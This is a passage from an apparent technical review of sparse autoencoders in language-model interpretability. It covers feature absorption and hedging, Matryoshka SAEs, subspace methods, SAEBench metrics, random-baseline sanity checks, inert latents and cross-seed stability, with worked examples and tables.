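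The S latent in one layer-3 SAE had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for variants of the word "short" did. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction. Removing it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers deleted the probe direction from this latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the information about S that the model used.

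To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on spelling than any other latent. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

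The true rate is probably higher, because this count misses cases where several latents share the letter or the main latent fires weakly. The count also fails after layer 17, when the model has already copied the letter to a later position. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the removal step with a measure of how much of the probe direction each latent contributes, so SAEBench can also test later layers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also scores partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

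### Too few latents, or too few active ones

Absorption can happen even when an SAE has a latent for every factor. Feature hedging is a different distortion that appears when an SAE has too few latents. A narrow SAE merges parts of correlated factors because this reduces its reconstruction error (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

Suppose an SAE has a latent for "in Africa" but none for "French-speaking", and the two attributes have perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose also that 40% of African cities in the data set are French-speaking, but only 10% of the others are. If the latent fires with value 1 on African cities only, the best direction for it to add is the average activation of African cities minus that of all others. This difference is the whole Africa direction plus 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 of the French direction. If a fifth of the cities are African, including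 the French part lowers the average squared error from 0.134 to 0.120.

The latent still fires on exactly the right cities, so the texts that activate it would not reveal the problem. But swapping it would also change the activation along the French direction. If the two factors were independent, the difference in averages, and therefore the latent, would contain no French component.

The same pressure arises when the dictionary is large enough but too few latents may fire. Suppose an SAE has latents for two perpendicular factors, A and B, but can use only one latent per input. Half the inputs on which the A latent fires contain A alone, and half contain both factors. If the latent points exactly along A, the average squared error on these inputs is 0.5, because the reconstruction omits B on half of them. Tilting the latent toward B, to (0.85, 0.53), reduces the error to 0.19. If two latents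 could fire, latents pointing exactly along A and B would give no error.

In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs mix factors when L0 is too low or too high, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. The first-letter results also depended on L0. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on words starting with other letters but missed many words they should have fired on, and at high L0 the reverse was true. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these figures as optimal settings, because the results also varied by letter.

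More latents should reduce hedging, but wider SAEs showed more absorption in the first-letter experiments. Changing the size therefore reduces one problem while worsening the other.

### No natural size

An SAE with more latents often divides concepts further, rather than reaching a size at which each latent corresponds to a basic unit of the model's knowledge. In a layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is harmless if the experimenter finds both latents. Makelov and colleagues report a more troublesome form, over-splitting, in which an attribute with only two values breaks up into many less interpretable latents.

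Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Suppose a dataset contains cities from three continents and with three languages, in all nine combinations. Six latents can represent these cities, with two active for each city, one for its continent and one for its language. Nine latents could instead represent one combination each, with only one active for each city. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, but that dictionary would do worse on RAVEL, which tests continent and language separately.

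In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others covered information it already had and could replace existing latents. In related work, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues report that this second SAE split an "Einstein" latent into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either look for basic units by other means or choose an SAE size to suit the task.

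This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that about 70% of the directions in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. But they counted a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. A latent that points along the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. Their result therefore does not rule out recombination. *Tree SAE* (2026) looks for shared content within a single SAE by averaging each latent's similarity to its closest neighbour. A high average suggests that several latents represent the same information.

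### Latents defined by what they do

Some latents may not correspond to any value of the input. Hoang and colleagues, borrowing terms from programming, call a latent value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. They call it pointer-like if it supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is.

They looked for pointer-like latents with four tasks, three of which the model could solve only from information in the prompt. In one of these, examples pair random trigger words with random labels, and the model has to give the right label when the triggers reappear among other words. They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of prompts, which left nine in the TopK SAE for this task. On prompts the model had answered correctly, removing all nine reduced accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar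 activity reduced it to 93.6% on average. None of the latents kept for the four tasks was among those selected for a city's country in the same SAE.

A list of attribute values would not include pointer-like latents, even though the model depends on them. Their effect on the output would not reveal a fixed meaning either. The researchers removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared how the model's scores for possible next words changed. Only three of the 239 pointer-like latents changed the output in one consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, because the word that should become more likely is different each time.

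The value-like latents often lacked a consistent effect on the output. Of the 10,632 country latents with enough data, only 25 had one consistent output direction. A further 14% in the ReLU SAE, 36% in the TopK SAE and 30% in the Matryoshka SAE showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Removing a latent always changes the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that change into different outputs depending on the prompt.

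These results come from one layer of one model, and many latents had no clear classification. A good attribute feature could also have inconsistent effects on the output, since a France latent should affect a question about country more than one about time zone. Still, the experiment shows that we can't reliably predict the effect of editing a latent from the texts on which it fires.

### Matryoshka SAEs

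Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to reduce splitting and absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and training asks several nested sets of them to rebuild the activation separately. With sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M, the loss is

loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

where âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The variant that Hoang and colleagues tested limits the number of active latents instead of adding a penalty. The small inner sets have to cover as much as they can with few latents, so they tend to learn general concepts, which leaves specific ones for the outer sets.

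The earlier toy frequencies show why this discourages absorption. The general factor is on alone in 20% of inputs and together with the specific factor in 5%. If the inner set contains only the general latent, and this latent fires whenever its factor is on, the inner set misses only the specific factor in 5% of inputs, so the inner error is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the specific latent has absorbed the general factor, the inner set reconstructs neither factor on those inputs, and the error is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by only 0.05λ, so it lowers the loss only if λ is above 1. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the loss for any positive λ, and Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003.

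However, the inner set is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Suppose the general latent adds an amount x of the specific direction whenever it fires. The inner set's error is then 0.20x² + 0.05(1 − x)². The full dictionary can correct the 5% of inputs that contain the specific factor but not the other 20%, so its error is 0.20x². The sum of the two errors is smallest at x = 0.11 rather than zero. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also found hedging in Matryoshka SAEs and propose weighting the nested losses to balance hedging against absorption.

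Nested SAEs still split an attribute across many latents. Hoang and colleagues needed 3,654 latents for country, more than in the TopK SAE, and only six of them had a consistent output direction. The experimenter also has to choose the nested sizes, so there is still no natural size.

### Dividing the whole space without labels

Huang and Hahn divide the entire activation into subspaces instead of using single directions. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), relies on an attribute having only one value at a time, as a city in France is not also in Japan. They argue that the directions for such mutually exclusive values can overlap in one subspace with little interference, while values that often occur together need directions closer to right angles. Each attribute would then have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

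The method learns a rotation R, which may include reflections, and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. For every activation h and block s, it finds the activation h′ that is closest within that block, then adjusts R to reduce the distances:

loss(R) = average over h of Σₛ ‖(Rh)ₛ − (Rh′)ₛ‖

An example with four cities shows why this can work. Let the first coordinate be +1 for Europe and −1 for Africa, and the second +1 for French and −1 for English. Paris is (1, 1), London (1, −1), Dakar (−1, 1) and Accra (−1, −1). On each axis, every city shares its value with another city, so the loss is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the values on each new axis are 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. The two cities at 0 still share a value, but the other two are each 1.41 from their nearest neighbour. The average distance is 0.71 per axis, so the loss over both axes is 1.41.

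The method also has a justification from information theory. Nearest-neighbour distances can be used to estimate entropy. Rotation does not change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropy of the separate blocks makes them less dependent on one another. The method can choose between rotations only if they change the distribution of the data, so it would fail on the round Gaussian cloud discussed earlier.

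The sizes of the subspaces are not known in advance. For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn began with blocks of 32 dimensions. At regular intervals, they estimated the mutual information between each pair of blocks, divided it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merged the pairs for which the result exceeded a threshold. Training stopped when no pair exceeded the threshold. In toy networks, the method recovered the correct groups of factors exactly or almost exactly. The errors in the larger cases arose mostly because training stopped improving before it reached the best rotation.

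### Tests on GPT-2 and larger models

The experiments on GPT-2 small used two tasks whose internal steps earlier researchers had already worked out. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Each of five tests changed one piece of information, such as the previous word or the starting year. The experiments swapped one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effect was spread across subspaces. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 if one of many subspaces has all of it. With four subspaces and effects of 4, 0, 0 and 0, it is 0.75.

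The table gives the score, averaged over the five tests, in three versions: the raw effect, the effect per dimension and the effect per unit of variance.

| Division of the activation | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Subspaces from clusters of SAE latents | 0.56 |
| PCA, better of two orderings | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. In the year test, swapping one subspace of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and no other subspace lowered it by more than 5.4. Clustering latents with similar directions, a natural way to turn values into attributes, did much better than PCA. On the raw effect, it also beat NDM in two tests at the end of the prompt, by 0.73 to 0.63 for the subject's position and 0.74 to 0.50 for the subject's name.

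The researchers chose NDM's settings by their scores on these same tests, which is some supervision. This does not explain NDM's lead over SAE clusters, since 22 of the 24 settings they tried scored above the best SAE cluster result. The text mattered too, since activations from a different text collection gave 0.61 instead of 0.71 with the same settings.

They also examined what each subspace encoded by finding inputs with similar values in it. In one layer, separate subspaces mostly encoded the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic, but two of the eleven had no clear interpretation.

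Huang and Hahn tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B with prompts about RAVEL's Nobel laureates that contradict facts the models have memorized, such as one stating that Max Planck won the prize in Literature. A model can answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory. In Qwen, swapping one 256-dimensional subspace stopped the model from answering from memory, while swapping a different 64-dimensional subspace affected only its use of the prompt. Huang and Hahn caution that they do not know the full mechanism, so these subspaces may carry information that supports the answer rather than the knowledge itself.

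NDM addresses the mismatch in granularity more directly than any change to an SAE's loss, because one subspace can hold all the values of an attribute. It also has no sparsity penalty to encourage absorption. But the number of subspaces in a layer ranged from 5 to 19 depending on the settings, so its subspaces have no natural size either. A starting size of 32 dimensions is probably also too coarse for attributes with few values. Huang and Hahn give sentiment as an example, and object texture in RAVEL may be another. Someone also still has to interpret each subspace.

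Correlated attributes remain the main obstacle. A city's country determines its continent, so the two have high mutual information. Huang and Hahn doubt that a model would naturally store them in separate subspaces, and they note that NDM might merge them even if the model did. Swapping the shared subspace would then change both attributes and lower Isolation. They therefore did not run RAVEL's own test, so there are no Cause or Isolation scores to compare with those of DAS.

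## Do high benchmark scores show that real features were found?

Nobody knows the true factors inside a language model, so researchers judge an SAE by its benchmark scores. A high score is evidence of real features only if an SAE without them would score lower. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this by training SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. On RAVEL, these SAEs scored as well as ordinary ones. However, the constraint left more room for learning than "close to random" suggests, which weakens the result as evidence against SAEs.

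### Eight metrics and over 200 SAEs

Many of the scores researchers now report come from SAEBench, a benchmark with eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order so that they could compare the designs directly.

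| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, predict a labelled concept such as a profession |
| Feature absorption | How much of a word's first letter is carried by latents other than the main ones for that letter |
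| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one attribute and leaves the others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

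SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A binary mask selects which latents to swap. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 labelled examples and test it on 3,000 more. Half of the training examples reward changing the target attribute, and the other half reward leaving another attribute unchanged. For an SAE with 65,000 latents, the mask has 65,000 entries to set. The score therefore reflects both the SAE and a supervised search through its latents.

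A swap can succeed by changing a few influential latents even if many others also carry the concept. The two ablation tests are stricter because zeroing latents removes a concept completely only if the experimenter has found all the latents that carry it.

For spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns gender along with profession. They then set the latents most important for gender to zero and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations:

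score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best achievable accuracy − accuracy before)

The best achievable accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the best achievable is 95%, the score is 20/35, or 57%.

Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. Researchers remove the latents that matter most for one class and record how far the accuracy of every classifier falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others. If removing the accountant latents lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 30 points and that of the others by 5 points each, the score for that class is 25 points.

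### Which designs lead, and what beats them

At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two ablation tests). TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. (A BatchTopK SAE fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each input.) The original ReLU design did worse than the others on five metrics, though with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 it had the best sparse probing accuracy of all.

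A researcher who judged these SAEs by reconstruction alone would therefore have passed over the design that best separated concepts. Increasing the number of latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design, but it made absorption worse, and in most designs it also made spurious correlation removal worse. Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided this on Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-160M, they had no advantage in spurious correlation removal, perhaps because a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

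The best L0 also depended on the metric. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were highest at an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that greater sparsity forces several concepts into each active latent.

They acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several tasks, but give few figures. The clearest comparison is on RAVEL, where a subspace and mask trained together on labels scored 87%, while Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs scored about 72%. The supervised method was trained for ten passes through the data and the SAE's mask for only two, so the gap may slightly overstate the supervised method's advantage. SAEs did better on interpretability, where they clearly beat neurons and principal components, and on sparse probing, where the best single coordinate of the activation reached only 65%.

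Karvonen and colleagues also trained one set of TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and another on the same network before training, with its random starting weights. SAEs from the trained network did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. A latent with a clear description may therefore reflect patterns in the text that even an untrained network preserves.

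On targeted probe perturbation, the SAEs from the random network scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because classifiers on the random network start from a lower accuracy. Still, the comparison with a random network shows which metrics respond to what a network has learned and which mostly do not.

### Recovery when the true features are known

Synthetic data allow a more direct check, because the experimenter chooses the factors. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

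They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0%, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 100%. They counted a factor as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The best match among 3,200 random directions would typically reach about 0.35, so chance matches are not a concern.

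| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find nearly every factor, so missing information does not explain the other designs' failure. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation separately.

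In the uneven case, the most common factor was on in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, and almost all the factors they recovered were common ones. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' theorem that an SAE should find the most common factors first, although that theorem concerns SAEs with too few latents.

A count of recovered factors gives a rare factor the same weight as a common one. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of factors account for 50–59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK may therefore have missed more than half the factors while recovering nearly all of those present in a typical activation. That would still be a problem for someone looking for a rare behaviour, but a 43% recovery rate does not mean that most of each activation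 is misdescribed.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations should be harder to decompose, since their synthetic factors are independent and real ones are correlated. But their test is harder in another respect, because random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. With 20 factors active at strength 1, overlap with the other 19 adds an error of about 0.44 to the reading of any one factor. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the typical cosine is about 0.02, so even 160 active random directions would give an error of only about 0.26.

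Larger synthetic tests can include correlations without this crowding. *SynthSAEBench* provides a generator of artificial activations with correlated factors, hierarchies and superposition, along with a standard data model for comparing SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it partly because scores on language models are often too noisy to distinguish SAE designs. SAEs trained on its data show some of the same problems as SAEs trained on language models, including poor probing results and a weak link between reconstruction quality and latent quality.

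Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark too. The table gives explained variance and the average cosine similarity between each true factor and its closest latent, first with 20 active latents and then with 100.

| Design | Explained variance | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% / 95% | 0.64 / 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84% / 89% | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 80% / 89% | 0.32 / 0.49 |
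| Matryoshka | 77% / 84% | 0.31 / 0.38 |

TopK again recovered the most features, and every design did better with 100 active latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which led SAEBench's tests of separation, came last. The settings came from the smaller synthetic experiment and may not have suited Matryoshka SAEs. Still, a design can apparently separate labelled concepts well while matching few of the directions that generated the data, or the reverse.

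Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that better reconstruction can come from fitting noise. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. On the synthetic data, these SAEs reduced reconstruction error by using accidental overlap between directions, without learning the true factors. This may help explain why Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder reconstructed activations best but gave the least stable codes.

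### SAEs with random parts

Nobody can count recovered factors in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues replaced part of the SAE with random numbers instead. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted kinds:

- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- A near-random decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
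- A frozen encoder fixes the random projection that drives each latent, and training adjusts only the latent's threshold and the decoder.

The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL |
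|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Near-random decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 55.4% |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 64.1% |

On RAVEL, the near-random decoder scored 0.8 points higher than the fully trained SAE, but the standard deviations are 4 to 5 points, so the two are indistinguishable. In separate single runs at an L0 of 160 or more, the frozen decoder scored 57–62%, the fully trained SAE 72–74%, and the near-random decoder up to 78%.

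No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches trained SAEs on every metric. They conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing, but that summary uses the best baseline for each metric. The near-random decoder matches trained SAEs on RAVEL but scores 12.6 points lower on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but scores 16.6 points lower on RAVEL.

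Their own significance tests also favour the trained SAEs. They made 30 comparisons per metric across two designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for RAVEL. Each SAE had three seeds, so a non-significant difference is only weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

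Each baseline also leaves half of the SAE free to learn, which matters most for interpretability. Automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder controls, and the encoder trains normally in the two decoder baselines. A near-random decoder's score of 88%, against 90% for the trained SAE, therefore shows that the score hardly depends on the decoder's directions, not that random latents are interpretable.

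The frozen encoder is the better test of that, and its latents did much worse. Only about 30% scored above 70%, where guessing gives 50%. That is still a surprisingly large minority for latents whose projections were never trained, so a few latents with convincing descriptions are poor evidence that training found anything.

### How much a near-random direction can learn

The near-random decoder produced the headline result on RAVEL, so its interpretation depends on what the cosine limit allows. Let r be a latent's random starting direction, and let u be any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. Training can move the latent's direction d as far as

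d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The length of d is still 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can set u to any direction at right angles to r, a space of 2,303 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. If u is the direction of a true factor, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that factor. A random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

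Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within the limit of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out latents that point exactly along a true factor, but latents could still have a large component along one, which is necessary for an intervention to have an effect.

Several latents can also combine their learned components, because RAVEL's mask can select any number of latents. Suppose 100 latents fire together with value 1, have random parts at right angles to one another, and share the same learned direction u. Their random parts sum to a vector of length 0.8 × √100 = 8, while their learned parts sum to one of length 0.6 × 100 = 60. The total has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with u. Swapping all 100 latents therefore changes the activation almost exactly along the factor, even though no single latent is close to it.

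We can check this account because the researchers varied the limit. The table also includes, as the limiting case, the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 85.2% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73.4% | 63.9% | 71.2% |
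| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69.1% | 63.7% | 68.1% |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 43.0% | 66.9% | 56.2% |

The last row suggests that RAVEL responds to learned directions, but that a small learned component is enough for most of the gain. Allowing a learned component of just 0.31 raised the RAVEL score by 11.9 points, three-quarters of the difference between a frozen decoder and a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues instead interpret the small decline between 0.80 and 0.95 as a sign that RAVEL is insensitive to what the decoder learns.

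A RAVEL score is therefore poor evidence about individual latents. An SAE with a high score may have latents that each point mostly in a random direction, so editing one of them would mostly add noise. Probing with one latent is not conclusive either, since the frozen decoder scored higher on that test than any of the near-random decoders.

### What an SAE scores when it does nothing

A swap that copies nothing scores close to 50% on RAVEL, so some of the matches are uninformative. In one run on Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder SAE scored 48.5% on RAVEL even though it explained none of the variance and probes on its latents did no better than guessing.

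The fully trained SAEs for the same layer scored 52.7% and 53.3%, and those for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B scored 51.1% and 51.2%. At these sites, a baseline can come within a few points of a trained SAE without separating anything. The edits probably came too late in the model to change its answers. Only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is therefore a real test of editing, although Korznikov and colleagues present the results as consistent across layers and models.

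At layer 12, poor reconstruction can also push a score below 50%, because SAEBench feeds the SAE's reconstruction into the model without adding back the part the SAE missed. A frozen encoder that explained 11% of the variance scored 40.0%. Training both halves of the SAE clearly helped. Measured from 50%, the fully trained SAE gained 22 points, compared with 14 for the frozen encoder in the earlier table and between 5 and 6 for the frozen decoder.

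The frozen encoder's 14 points are the result hardest to reconcile with treating RAVEL as a test of the latents. Each of its latents responds to a random projection of the activation, and the decoder learned only to rebuild activations from those responses. A mask trained on labels then selected a set of latents that changed one attribute more than the others. A good part of an SAE's score may therefore come from the supervised mask and the size of the dictionary.

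### Searching through thousands of latents

The same concern applies whenever a researcher looks for the best latent among many. Suppose someone tests 73,728 latents for a link with a concept and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time. If no latent has a real link, about 3,700 will still pass.

Statisticians handle this with false-discovery control, which limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results. This requires estimating how many latents would pass by chance, which a standard formula can do if the test's behaviour under chance is known. But a latent can also pass for systematic reasons, such as firing on long texts or on a common word that happens to accompany the concept.

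An SAE with random parts gives a baseline that includes these effects. For example, if 60% of a trained SAE's latents passed an interpretability threshold and 30% did in an SAE with a frozen random encoder, up to half of the trained SAE's passes might not depend on a learned encoder. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a trained SAE could find a real feature where a random one passes by luck.

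Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside every new design, on the same data and with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each metric. A large gap would be better evidence than a high score. On sparse probing, researchers should also subtract the raw activation's score. Karvonen and colleagues found that single coordinates at the same layer score 65%, so the near-random decoder's 65.9% is almost no improvement and the trained SAE's 72.1% is a modest one.

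### Latents that match but never fire

Comparing directions can give false positives even when the true factors are known. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to store 32 factors in 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, matched each factor to the latent with the most similar direction, and checked whether that latent fired when the factor was on.

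In the better SAE, which allowed four active latents, all 22 factors had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of the matched latents had a cosine above 0.999 but never fired for their factor. Removing such a latent can't affect the output, because its value is already zero.

The explanation is that some pairs of factors point in opposite directions. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted one latent as recovering both the first and eighth factors, whose directions had a cosine of −0.9998. That latent fired on every input that contained only the first factor and on none that contained only the eighth. A matching rule that took the sign into account would have rejected the match to the eighth factor without any intervention. The AbsTopK design of Nelson and colleagues avoids the problem by letting a latent take negative values.

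The silent latents could still be used for editing. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, the output for the eighth factor rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A latent that is useless for detecting a factor can still be effective for adding it, so detection and editing need separate tests. RAVEL's swaps use only the values that latents take on real inputs, so they would miss this editing effect.

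The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold were inert in a poorer SAE with 13 active latents. This figure is less reliable. It is 17 of all 22 matches, and most of the 22 fell below the threshold. In a second run with stricter control of the computation, 18 of the 22 factors passed, and three of those 18 matches (17%) never fired. The share of factors this SAE recovered rose from about 11% to 82% between the runs, so neither 77% nor 17% is a dependable estimate of how common inert matches are.

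Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. One case in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The evidence comes from one independent researcher's work on a few small SAEs. It shows that this failure can happen, and that checking whether a matched latent fires is an easy way to catch it.

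### Would another training run find the same features?

If the latents are real units of a model's knowledge, training again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that different seeds give different features, which is evidence against the latents being real units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* examines the related question of how closely SAEs trained on less data match one trained on 500 million tokens.

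The researchers paired each latent in the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference SAE to maximize total similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent had an agreed counterpart if its partner was the same in both pairings. It was shared if both cosine similarities also exceeded 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: agreed counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: agreed counterpart | ReLU: shared |
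|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By contrast, reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens, and scores for sparse probing, interpretability and RAVEL did not improve steadily with more data. Two SAEs can therefore have similar scores even when most of their latents differ. This would be hard to explain if a score depended on finding one particular set of true features.

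Two latents may not represent the same feature even when both pairings match them, so this agreement is only weak evidence of a shared feature. In one example, both pairings matched a latent for words about cancer and medical research with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. The descriptions agreed only in the most similar of the three example pairs, where both latents fired on comparative adjectives, such as those before "than".

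The agreement may also arise partly because the two SAEs started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely among thousands of latents unless the SAEs shared those starting weights. Latents that had moved only part of the way from them would still resemble each other, whatever they had learned. Korznikov and colleagues observed such slow movement in a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 80% (the final value was 86%), but most directions had hardly changed.

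The same study found that interpretability can improve when the training data become less representative. The researchers chose activations that lay far apart instead of sampling them at random. With 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average length of the activations by 29%. Across all the models and designs, it gave higher automated interpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but it generally gave worse reconstruction and lower scores on RAVEL, which measures how well attributes are separated.

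Information can be stable across seeds even when individual latents are not. According to the study's summary of related work, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across seeds. Training with different seeds may therefore produce different axes within the same subspace. A feature for an attribute like country needs only the subspace to be stable, so two SAEs could represent country in the same subspace even if they shared no individual latents.

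## Do a few labels or weak labels close the gap?

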